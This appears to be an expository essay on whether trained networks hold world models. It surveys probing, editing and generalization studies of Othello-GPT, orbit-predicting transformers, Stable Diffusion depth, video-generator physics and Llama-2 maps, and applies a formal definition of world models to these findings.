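A network's representation might also be useful only for its original task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with an inductive-bias probe. The researchers train an existing network further on a few examples of a new task and observe how it generalizes. They don't decode its activations, as the word "probe" might suggest. If the network organizes its inputs by their underlying state, it should give the same answer on the new task for two histories that lead to the same state.

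Their main example is a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted the next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They used a program that searches for a formula to summarize the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law.

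The comparison may have been unfair about mass, because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass and the positions may not have contained enough information to work out m₁. That doesn't explain why three of the five formulas left out distance, which can be calculated directly from the positions. The experiment is good evidence that the network had not organized orbits in a way that made Newton's law easy to learn. It is weaker evidence about what the network represented while predicting orbits, because further training tests how a network learns something new.

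Othello gave a similar result. On new tasks that depended only on the board, a transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 (1 is perfect) for treating alike any move histories that led to the same board. An untrained transformer scored 0.708, so the training gave no advantage by this measure, though it did help four other kinds of network.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. When they trained networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards were often wrong but still had exactly the right legal next moves. Two boards with the same legal moves now will usually have different ones later, so a network that kept only the current legal moves would soon make mistakes. A transformer can avoid this because it can use the full list of moves played so far at every step and compute the missing details when they matter.

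### Perspective and shadows

Pictures also have rules that can be checked. In a photograph, parallel lines in the scene that recede from the camera meet at a single vanishing point. A point moving along the direction (a, b, c) from (X, Y, Z) reaches (X + ta, Y + tb, Z + tc) at time t. A camera with focal length f projects its horizontal position to f(X + ta)/(Z + tc), which approaches fa/c as t grows. This limit doesn't depend on the starting point, so the two edges of a road and the tops of the walls beside it must converge in the same place. If a generated corridor has several vanishing points where it should have one, no single camera could have taken the picture.

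Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, looked for such errors in generators including Stable Diffusion XL, Kandinsky and PixArt-α. They trained three classifiers to tell generated pictures from photographs. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another only line segments, and the third only an estimate of the perspective at each pixel. None received the picture itself, so they could not rely on color or texture.

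The researchers scored the classifiers by area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier rates a random generated picture as more likely to be generated than a random photograph. Guessing scores 0.5, and the three classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97. On indoor pictures that a pixel-based classifier could not tell from photographs (0.51), the classifier that used only line segments scored 0.82. Classifiers trained on Kandinsky's pictures also worked on pictures from most other generators, including DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly.

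These scores show that the geometry of generated pictures differed from that of photographs, but they are not error rates. A classifier could succeed because generated rooms contained more windows or longer lines, even if every line was in a possible place. The researchers did show pictures in which the classifiers responded to real mistakes, such as two chairs casting shadows from different lights. Counting pictures that no camera position or light source could explain would measure rule-breaking more directly.

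Sarkar and colleagues cite the finding that Stable Diffusion represents depth internally, and conclude that generators cannot fully turn such information into accurate geometry. They may be right, but a network could also estimate well which regions are near without representing the camera or the light source at all. Geometric errors have persisted since the models they tested. *ControlVP* (2025) describes inconsistent vanishing points as a prominent fault in text-to-image models and corrects them by adding guidance from the outlines of buildings.

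### Physics in generated videos

Bingyi Kang and colleagues asked in 2024 whether video generators learn laws of motion. They trained diffusion models on videos from a simple physics simulator, so they knew which speeds and sizes the training data covered. According to the survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), larger models became almost perfect within the training range but failed outside it and on new combinations. Their outputs resembled the nearest familiar case, as if they had memorized examples instead of a rule. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) tested eight models on real scenes and also found that none had a deep understanding of physics, though it left open whether more training would help.

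In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found a different pattern in three open video generators. They specified different values of a physical quantity, such as gravity, through a text prompt or opening frames, then calculated the value that the finished video implied. The invented figures below show what different explanations would predict for gravity, in meters per second squared, if familiar values ended at 15.

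| Explanation | Request 12 | Request 15 | Request 20 | Request 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows the request | 12 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| It copies the nearest familiar case | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| It returns to one default | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| The random seed sets the value (seed A) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The random seed sets the value (seed B) | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Two of the three generators behaved like the last two rows. The seed, which sets the starting noise, affected the physics much more than the request did. With CogVideoX-5B, a thrown ball followed a smooth arc, but the implied gravity stayed nearly the same whatever the prompt specified and changed with the seed. The same measurement recovered the correct values from simulator videos. DynamiCrafter's balls bounced back to almost their full height regardless of the bounciness requested, although only a quarter of those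 videos had motion regular enough to measure.

The arcs had the right shape but the wrong gravitational acceleration. This suggests a problem with connecting the prompt to the motion, since a model that had learned no regularities about falling objects would be unlikely to produce such consistent arcs. The test scenes were much plainer than ordinary video, which may have weakened the connection further. They also gave little indication of scale, so a generator could not determine how many pixels a ball should fall per second. Even without a scale, though, it should show the same ball falling faster on Jupiter than on the Moon.

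Some generators available in 2026 are stronger than these, but automatic judgments of newer ones need care. *Principia* (2026) reports that video generators fail tests of the relations that physical laws impose. It also tested how well models that take video and text as input can tell physically consistent videos from inconsistent ones. Most performed near chance, and the best was right 67 percent of the time.

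### Information inside, errors outside

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that video generators contain more physical information than their outputs reveal. They used existing videos of possible events and impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. They ran a generator's denoising process backward from each finished video to noise, to obtain the activations the generator would have had while producing that video. They then trained linear probes on these activations to tell possible from impossible events.

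The probes averaged about 81 percent accuracy on WAN-1.3B, a small generator, compared with 71 percent on V-JEPA 2, a network trained to predict representations of hidden parts of videos. Linear probes on the compressed video that the generator receives scored 50 percent, the same as guessing. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the generator itself constructs the physical signal.

Ghorbani challenges that baseline, and had already shown that in generators of human movement, a model's own estimate of the result can close most of a similar gap. Ghorbani measured the size of local changes between frames in WAN 2.1's compressed videos, a fixed calculation that needs no training. A linear predictor using this measure picked out the impossible video from a matched pair 78 percent of the time. This can't be compared directly with the 81 percent, because choosing between paired videos is easier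 than judging them one at a time. The result does show that the compressed video already contained the information, and that the generator put it into a form that a linear probe could use.

Esmati and colleagues also added random noise to one block of layers at a time and measured how far their probes' plausibility scores for the resulting videos fell. In WAN, noise in the early blocks had the largest effect, peaking around blocks 3 to 5, while plausibility was easiest to decode at block 22. Random noise can disrupt all the information that later layers depend on, so this result doesn't identify a physical variable that the model uses. A better test would be to change the network's internal representation of a falling object's speed and check that only the object's motion changed.

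Recognizing an impossible event is also different from generating a possible one. A person may notice at once that a drawing of a bicycle is wrong and still be unable to draw one correctly. The probed videos came from outside the model, so the probes tested recognition rather than generation. To show that a generator had the right information when it made a mistake, researchers would need to decode the correct outcome from the model while it was producing the faulty video.

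Research on language models has come closer to this. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. They then had the model answer the same question several times and used a probe to choose one of the answers. This helped with questions the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. The probes transferred poorly between kinds of question, so they had not found one general signal of truth. Also, a signal that an answer is probably wrong may not indicate which answer is right.

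### What an error can mean

Suppose an image generator draws a lamp between two chairs, and one chair's shadow points toward the lamp. The mistake could have at least four causes, each of which would produce different experimental results.

| Cause | What an experimenter would find |
|---|---|
| The network does not represent the lamp's position | Flexible probes do no better on activations than on simple baselines, and edits fail |
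| It represents the position but does not use it for shadows | Probes find the position, but editing it moves neither shadow |
| It uses the position only in some places | Editing it moves one shadow correctly and leaves the other unchanged |
| The decoder introduces the error | The compressed picture is correct, but the shadow changes when the decoder turns it into pixels |

The decoder is the easiest part to check. If an experimenter compresses and decodes a photograph with correct shadows and the shadows survive, the decoder can handle them and the error probably arose earlier. In a language model, the counterpart of the decoder is the rule that selects a token from the model's probabilities. In the chess experiments, Balogh and Jelasity switched from always taking the most probable token to sampling among the top four. With White still playing the network's preferred moves, the share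 of games with an illegal reply rose from 29 to 62 percent for the network trained on human games. The network was the same in both cases, so the selection rule caused the extra errors.

To separate the other causes, the experimenter would edit the lamp's position and measure both shadows in many scenes. A network that uses the position only locally will respond correctly in some places and fail in others, much as Othello-GPT's rules each cover a small part of the board. As the Rayworld experiments showed, failed edits alone don't prove that the position is missing. The best evidence that it is missing would be two scenes that differ only in the lamp's position but produce the same activations, because no later layer could then distinguish them.

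A small amount of further training can also help show whether a model lacks information or has it but doesn't use it. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) found that objects in generated videos fall too slowly. Training a small set of added weights on 100 examples corrected this, even in situations not among the examples. The paper concludes that the generators already contained physical knowledge that needed activating. This is plausible, since 100 examples are very few for learning mechanics from nothing. But the added weights might have learned only to speed up falling objects, which could also work in new scenes. A prompt that specifies the Moon's gravity would help distinguish these explanations, because objects should fall more slowly there.

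### A lookup table that follows every rule

Inferring a world model from good outputs is no safer than inferring its absence from errors. A generator that produces a video of a falling apple may represent gravity, but *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that it may only be following a prompt in which the apple falls.

For example, a counter starts at position 1 on a line with three positions. Each move is left, right or stay, and moves off the end are illegal. One program stores the counter's position and updates it after every move. Another stores a table of the legal next moves after every possible history of up to 10 moves. The table has only 9,800 histories, so it easily fits on a computer. Both programs correctly identify the legal next moves within that limit. The table also passes the compression and distinction tests, as long as the continuations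 are short enough, because all its entries are correct.

Other tests distinguish the two programs. The table has no entry for a sequence of 11 moves. Some of the chess networks failed in a similar way, becoming suddenly unreliable once games passed 150 moves, the longest in their training data. Changing the first program's stored position from 1 to 2 corrects all its later answers at once, while the table has no stored position to change. The programs would also learn new facts differently. If a light is on after "right, left, right", the first program can associate the light with position 2 and predict it for every history that ends there, while the table gains an entry for that one history.

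A trained network can fall anywhere between the two programs, though it is unlikely to be a literal table. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, suspects that people form compact models partly because their memory and processing speed are limited, while a large network has room for a huge number of specific rules. A person who had to memorize 9,800 histories would soon start tracking the counter instead.

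## One set of criteria applied to all the findings

Whether a trained network has a world model depends partly on how demanding the definition is. In 2025, Li and colleagues, who between them had worked on the Othello and Stable Diffusion studies, proposed a definition that researchers can test on any network. It suits the kind of evidence they had collected, but the Othello board, Stable Diffusion's depth and Llama-2's maps do not meet it equally well.

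### The definition

Let W be the world behind the data, X the network's input and Y its output. An observation function α turns the world into input, as a camera turns a room into pixels. The network works in two stages. The first, f₁, computes the activations Z at some layer, and the second, f₂, computes the output from them:

W —α→ X —f₁→ Z —f₂→ Y

A world model M is a simplified version of the world for which

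φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

Here φ₁ simplifies the world directly, g is a probe that reads the activations, and ∘ means that functions are applied from right to left. Both routes from the world to M must give about the same result.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. W includes the reviewers and their feelings, X is the text, and M is the reviewer's attitude. A person provides φ₁ by labeling each review as positive or negative. The probe g reads a single neuron, which predicted those labels as well as the best methods of the time.

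Researchers must choose φ₁ and g from sets of functions they declared simple in advance, such as weighted sums. Without that limit, every network would count as having a world model, because one could pick any g and define φ₁ as g ∘ f₁ ∘ α. Simplicity is harder to define for φ₁, since nobody can write down the world that produced an Amazon review. Li and colleagues accept any description that a person can readily understand, and admit that this is vague.

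Four further terms narrow the definition. A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple function h can compute it from the input, meaning that no such h satisfies h = g ∘ f₁. A model can easily fail this test. For example, the state of a pendulum is its angle and speed. Suppose a network receives only the angle, ten times a second, and a probe finds the speed in its activations. If the last two angles are 10 and 13 degrees, the speed is about (13 − 10)/0.1, or 30 degrees per second. This is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the network may have learned nothing. Li and colleagues cite a general result of this kind by the mathematician Floris Takens. If a system's state consists of n numbers, 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are normally enough to reconstruct the state, up to a smooth distortion.

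A world model is *emergent* if no comparably simple function h can read it from the output, meaning that no such h satisfies h ∘ f₂ = g. This criterion excludes unsurprising findings. For example, a network trained to rate the sentiment of reviews has to represent sentiment somewhere.

A *causal* world model determines some aspect A of the output. If h here maps the output to A, the condition is h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g, where φ₂ predicts A from M alone. Radford and colleagues got negative reviews when they held the sentiment neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. The neuron does not determine every character, so this world model is causal but not causally complete. Causal completeness would require φ₂ ∘ g = f₂.

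This equation can hold on ordinary inputs even for a representation the network never uses, like a − b in the second invented disc generator. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing the equation on activations that no real input produces.

Finally, a world model is *local* if the equations hold only for part of the world, W′. For example, a language model might track objects in simple stories but not in legal contracts. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose networks can have only local world models.

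### The three findings compared

The table applies the definition using weighted sums as the simple functions. Because "local" describes a model's scope, the last row shows whether researchers have established where the model holds.

| Condition | Othello board | Depth in Stable Diffusion | Maps in Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple map | Met. A linear probe identifies 99.6 percent of squares. | Met for estimated depth. The error is 0.47, against 0.95 for an untrained network. | Met. R² is 0.911 for places worldwide. |
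| Learned | Met. A linear probe does much worse on the list of moves. | Met. Linear probes do much worse on the untrained network and on the image compressor. | Doubtful. Static word vectors already contain a rough map. |
| Emergent | Met. Different boards can allow the same moves. | Doubtful. The finished picture displays depth, and nobody has run the exact test. | Doubtful. The output may reveal as much as the activations. |
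| Causal | Met, but not complete. Edits change the moves, though the network also has shortcuts late in the game. | Met for layout. Untested for distance alone. | Doubtful. The edits to Llama-2 changed single neurons, not coordinates. |
| Known scope (local) | Met. The board is decodable throughout legal games, less accurately near the end. | Untested beyond 617 coherent pictures. | Doubtful. The map is good for well-known places and poor for New York City. |

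The Othello board counts as learned because discs flip. When Brodjian and colleagues removed flipping and let players place discs next to existing ones, a linear probe scored 0.988 on both the raw list of moves and the trained network. The board is just as decodable from that network, but it doesn't count as learned because the probe recovers it equally well from the moves alone.

The "emergent" result for Othello depends on the argument that no function of the ideal output could recover the whole board. Brodjian and colleagues had to leave out edits that changed a disc's color without changing any legal move. In such positions, the ideal output is the same for both colors.

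The Othello edits fit the notation only loosely. In the causal condition, Z is a layer that carries all the information from f₁ to f₂, but the researchers edited several layers, and only at the latest move. Li and colleagues regard this as a set of separate interventions, one per layer.

Some evidence suggests that Llama-2 has one map covering different kinds of place. Gurnee and Tegmark left out each kind of place in turn when training probes, then tested the probes on that kind. For the largest model, leaving a kind out raised the proximity error only from 0.113 to 0.147, where 0.5 is chance. The timeline of songs, films and books was less unified, as the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271.

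### Does Llama-2 learn its maps?

Li and colleagues raise this doubt themselves, since co-occurrence counts already contain a rough map. Their argument applies to a network that takes such counts as input. But Llama-2's input is a short string of tokens, such as "Fenway Park", which contains no counts. The counts describe the training text, so they could help Llama-2 only if training stored their effects in its weights.

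The answer therefore depends on what X means. If X is the name, a suitable baseline is a linear probe on the vectors that represent the name's tokens before the first layer. Barenholtz averaged these vectors for the smallest Llama-2 and got an R² of 0.53 for latitude, compared with 0.88 at the best layer tested. By this measure the network's layers add a great deal, even though training also shaped the token vectors, which raises the baseline. If X is the whole training text, static vectors for Wikipedia articles are a better baseline. They reached 0.79, so a much simpler method can extract most of the map.

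People who call the maps superficial are usually thinking of the whole training text, so the condition remains doubtful. But the baseline for the whole text tests whether making a map requires a deep network. It doesn't show that Llama-2 received the map in its input.

### Does the finished picture give depth away?

Depth fails the condition only if a *simple* function can read it from the output. It isn't enough that anyone can see in a finished picture that a car is in front of a house, even if depth therefore seems to be part of the output and something the network would have to represent. MiDaS, which supplied the labels, is a large network, not a simple function. If it counted as simple, depth could never be emergent, because every label is by construction a function of the finished picture. Li and colleagues require parallel functions for the output and the activations, so a study that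 applies a weighted sum to the activations must also apply one to the output.

Chen and colleagues came closest to this test with their linear probe on a layer of the image compressor. The probe's depth error was 0.84 even when the grid was fully denoised, which suggests that depth is emergent if only weighted sums count as simple. But that layer is not the denoising network's output, and a probe that could compare neighboring positions might do much better, since blur and occlusion involve more than one position.

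The labels also show a gap in the first condition. A generated picture of a hotel room has no W, because the model's input is a caption and random noise, and no α produced that noise from a room. Chen and colleagues therefore had to take their labels from Y, at the opposite end of the diagram. Pictures of known scenes, like Ding's computer-generated spheres, would have a W.

Llama-2's maps may not count as emergent for a purely mathematical reason. The network outputs 32,000 scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, which it converts to probabilities. Each score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, and even the largest model has only 8,192 of these. Because there are more scores than activations, another set of weighted sums can normally recover the activations from the scores. A linear probe on the scores could then read almost anything that a linear probe can read from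 the last layer. Othello-GPT has 512 activations and only 60 outputs, so its activations can't be recovered this way. Li and colleagues warn that linear functions are hard to compare between spaces of very different sizes. A fairer test for Llama-2 would let the probe use only a limited number of output scores.

### Changing what counts as simple

The "learned" result can change with the probe. These probe scores come from Brodjian and colleagues.

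| World and probe | Raw input | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello, linear | 0.792 | 0.577 | 0.975 |
| Standard Othello, non-linear | 0.809 | 0.583 | 0.976 |
| Rayworld with 5 rays, linear | 0.277 | 0.855 | 0.850 |
| Rayworld with 5 rays, non-linear | 0.829 | 0.871 | 0.883 |

The Othello board counts as learned whether the probe is linear or non-linear. In Rayworld, a linear probe does far better on the trained network than on the raw frames, so the state of the discs seems to be learned. With a non-linear probe, most of that advantage disappears.

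It also disappears if the probe stays linear but the baseline is an untrained network instead of the raw frames. Li and colleagues suggest this kind of baseline, a random function from X to Z, for cases where the two spaces differ greatly in size. Random layers turn a few brightness values per frame into 512 numbers that mix those values together. A weighted sum of these numbers can approximate functions that no weighted sum of the original values could.

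The choice of what counts as simple also matters for depth. Chen and colleagues mention that Kim and colleagues independently used non-linear probes to find depth in a different diffusion model. If only weighted sums count as simple, that finding would not qualify as a world model, even if the network relied on depth as much as Stable Diffusion does.

The result also depends on how researchers simplify the world, as with the "mine" and "yours" labels for Othello. A failed test therefore rules out only one choice of φ₁ and g. To avoid chance matches, researchers should specify their functions before testing and report results for more than one class of probe.

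### Methods that transfer

Researchers who study image generators can follow language-model research in looking for the coordinates a network itself uses. The Othello labels are the clearest example, but Gurnee and Tegmark found similar evidence in Llama-2. They reduced the activations to their strongest components and retrained the probes. The probes needed far fewer components to predict the order of places and dates accurately than to predict their exact values. This suggests that the model stores an arrangement, which the probe learns to convert into degrees and years. They conjecture that the model represents each place as a mixture of nearby reference points at several scales. To find such points, they propose sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. An image generator might represent an object by its width and position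 in the picture instead of its distance, much like the descriptions that made steering work in Rayworld.

Baselines from raw data are also useful in both debates. Barenholtz recommends reporting every decoding result alongside the score that static word vectors achieve on the same items. Researchers should also say whether the network's advantage is a finer version of the same sorting or a different kind of structure. The method takes little work and applies to more than maps. For example, averaged word vectors distinguished sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for language models.

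For pictures, one baseline could be the average depth at each position, since objects at the bottom of a photograph are usually near the camera. Another could be a probe on colors and edges. An untrained network can't replace these baselines, because it hasn't learned any of the regularities of photographs.

Language researchers, in turn, can learn from how Chen and colleagues followed a representation through the generation process. Chen and colleagues also varied how many denoising steps they edited and found that editing more than the first few had almost no additional effect. Researchers could probe a language model for a character's location after each sentence of a story it is writing, and edit that location at different points. However, denoising steps revise a single picture, whereas each new sentence extends a text whose earlier words stay fixed, so the decoded location may change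 between sentences because the character has moved.

Edited pictures also make side effects easy to see. Chen and colleagues produced a series of pictures of a moving motorbike by editing only the foreground representation and keeping the caption and starting noise the same. A viewer can check whether the road or the light also changed. Researchers often score edits to language models by the next word alone, which hides such effects. After moving a cup in a model's representation of a room, they could have the model describe the whole room and check that the cup stays in its new place throughout. Radford's experiment was closer to this kind of test, since people judged longer passages that the network wrote with the sentiment neuron held fixed.

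### Standards that do not transfer

Researchers have exact ground truth for every edit only when they simulate the world themselves, as in Othello. The success rate of the Othello edits is therefore an unreasonable standard for Stable Diffusion, where a perfect edit could still score poorly if MiDaS's depth estimate for the new picture was wrong.

Researchers who use depth labels estimated by MiDaS should check them with a second estimator of a different design, in case MiDaS and the image generator make the same mistakes. The place labels used to test Llama-2 don't need this check because they are measured coordinates.

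But latitude and longitude are a human coordinate system, which causes a different problem. Longitude runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so two islands at 179 and −179 have labels that differ by 358, although they are only 2 degrees apart. A linear probe has to put them at opposite ends of a line. When Barenholtz left Oceania out of the probe's training, the median longitude error for Pythia was 181 degrees, which is more than any two places on a globe can differ. Training the probe to predict three coordinates for a point on a sphere would remove the break. Othello squares and depth values don't wrap around, so they need no such correction.

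### Is the definition too weak?

Some researchers would not call any of these three findings a world model, because the 2025 criteria leave out change over time. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires a state that evolves and reflects the consequences of actions, which excludes representations that encode content without modeling change. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* likewise includes dynamics in its definition. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) describes the missing condition precisely. If h encodes an observation x as a state, and f̂ predicts the next state after an action a, the condition is

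f̂(h(xₜ), aₜ) = h(xₜ₊₁).

Encoding the present and predicting one step ahead must give the same state as waiting for the world to change and encoding the result.

Othello-GPT does well on the 2025 criteria but would have trouble with this condition, because it has no step that turns one finished board into the next. But it does represent some information about change. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reports that a linear probe can identify which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs made the network predict moves as if the disc had not flipped. The average number of errors in its predictions, measured against the board with that disc unflipped, fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

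*A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (2026) distinguishes these kinds of evidence. Under its scheme, neither a successful probe nor a successful edit shows that the network has a natural way of getting from one state to the next.

The criteria also don't cover behavior. A network could satisfy them in its middle layers and still produce illegal moves or impossible shadows. Li and colleagues reply that they wanted a minimal definition, and that the heated disputes are about how networks work, not how accurate they are. They agree that actions and their results are an important extension. Their definition is stricter than common usage in one respect. A simulator that its makers call a world model, such as Ha and Schmidhuber's, contains one by these criteria only if its activations pass the tests.

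The reply is convincing for still pictures and maps. The depth of a photographed room and the location of Paris don't change while a network runs, so requiring dynamics would exclude both without revealing anything about the networks. The reply is less convincing about behavior. Li and colleagues say that the crucial question is often whether good performance will carry over to new situations, yet none of their conditions measures this directly. The idea of a local model comes closest, but researchers can only find out where such a model stops working by testing the network's behavior on unfamiliar cases.
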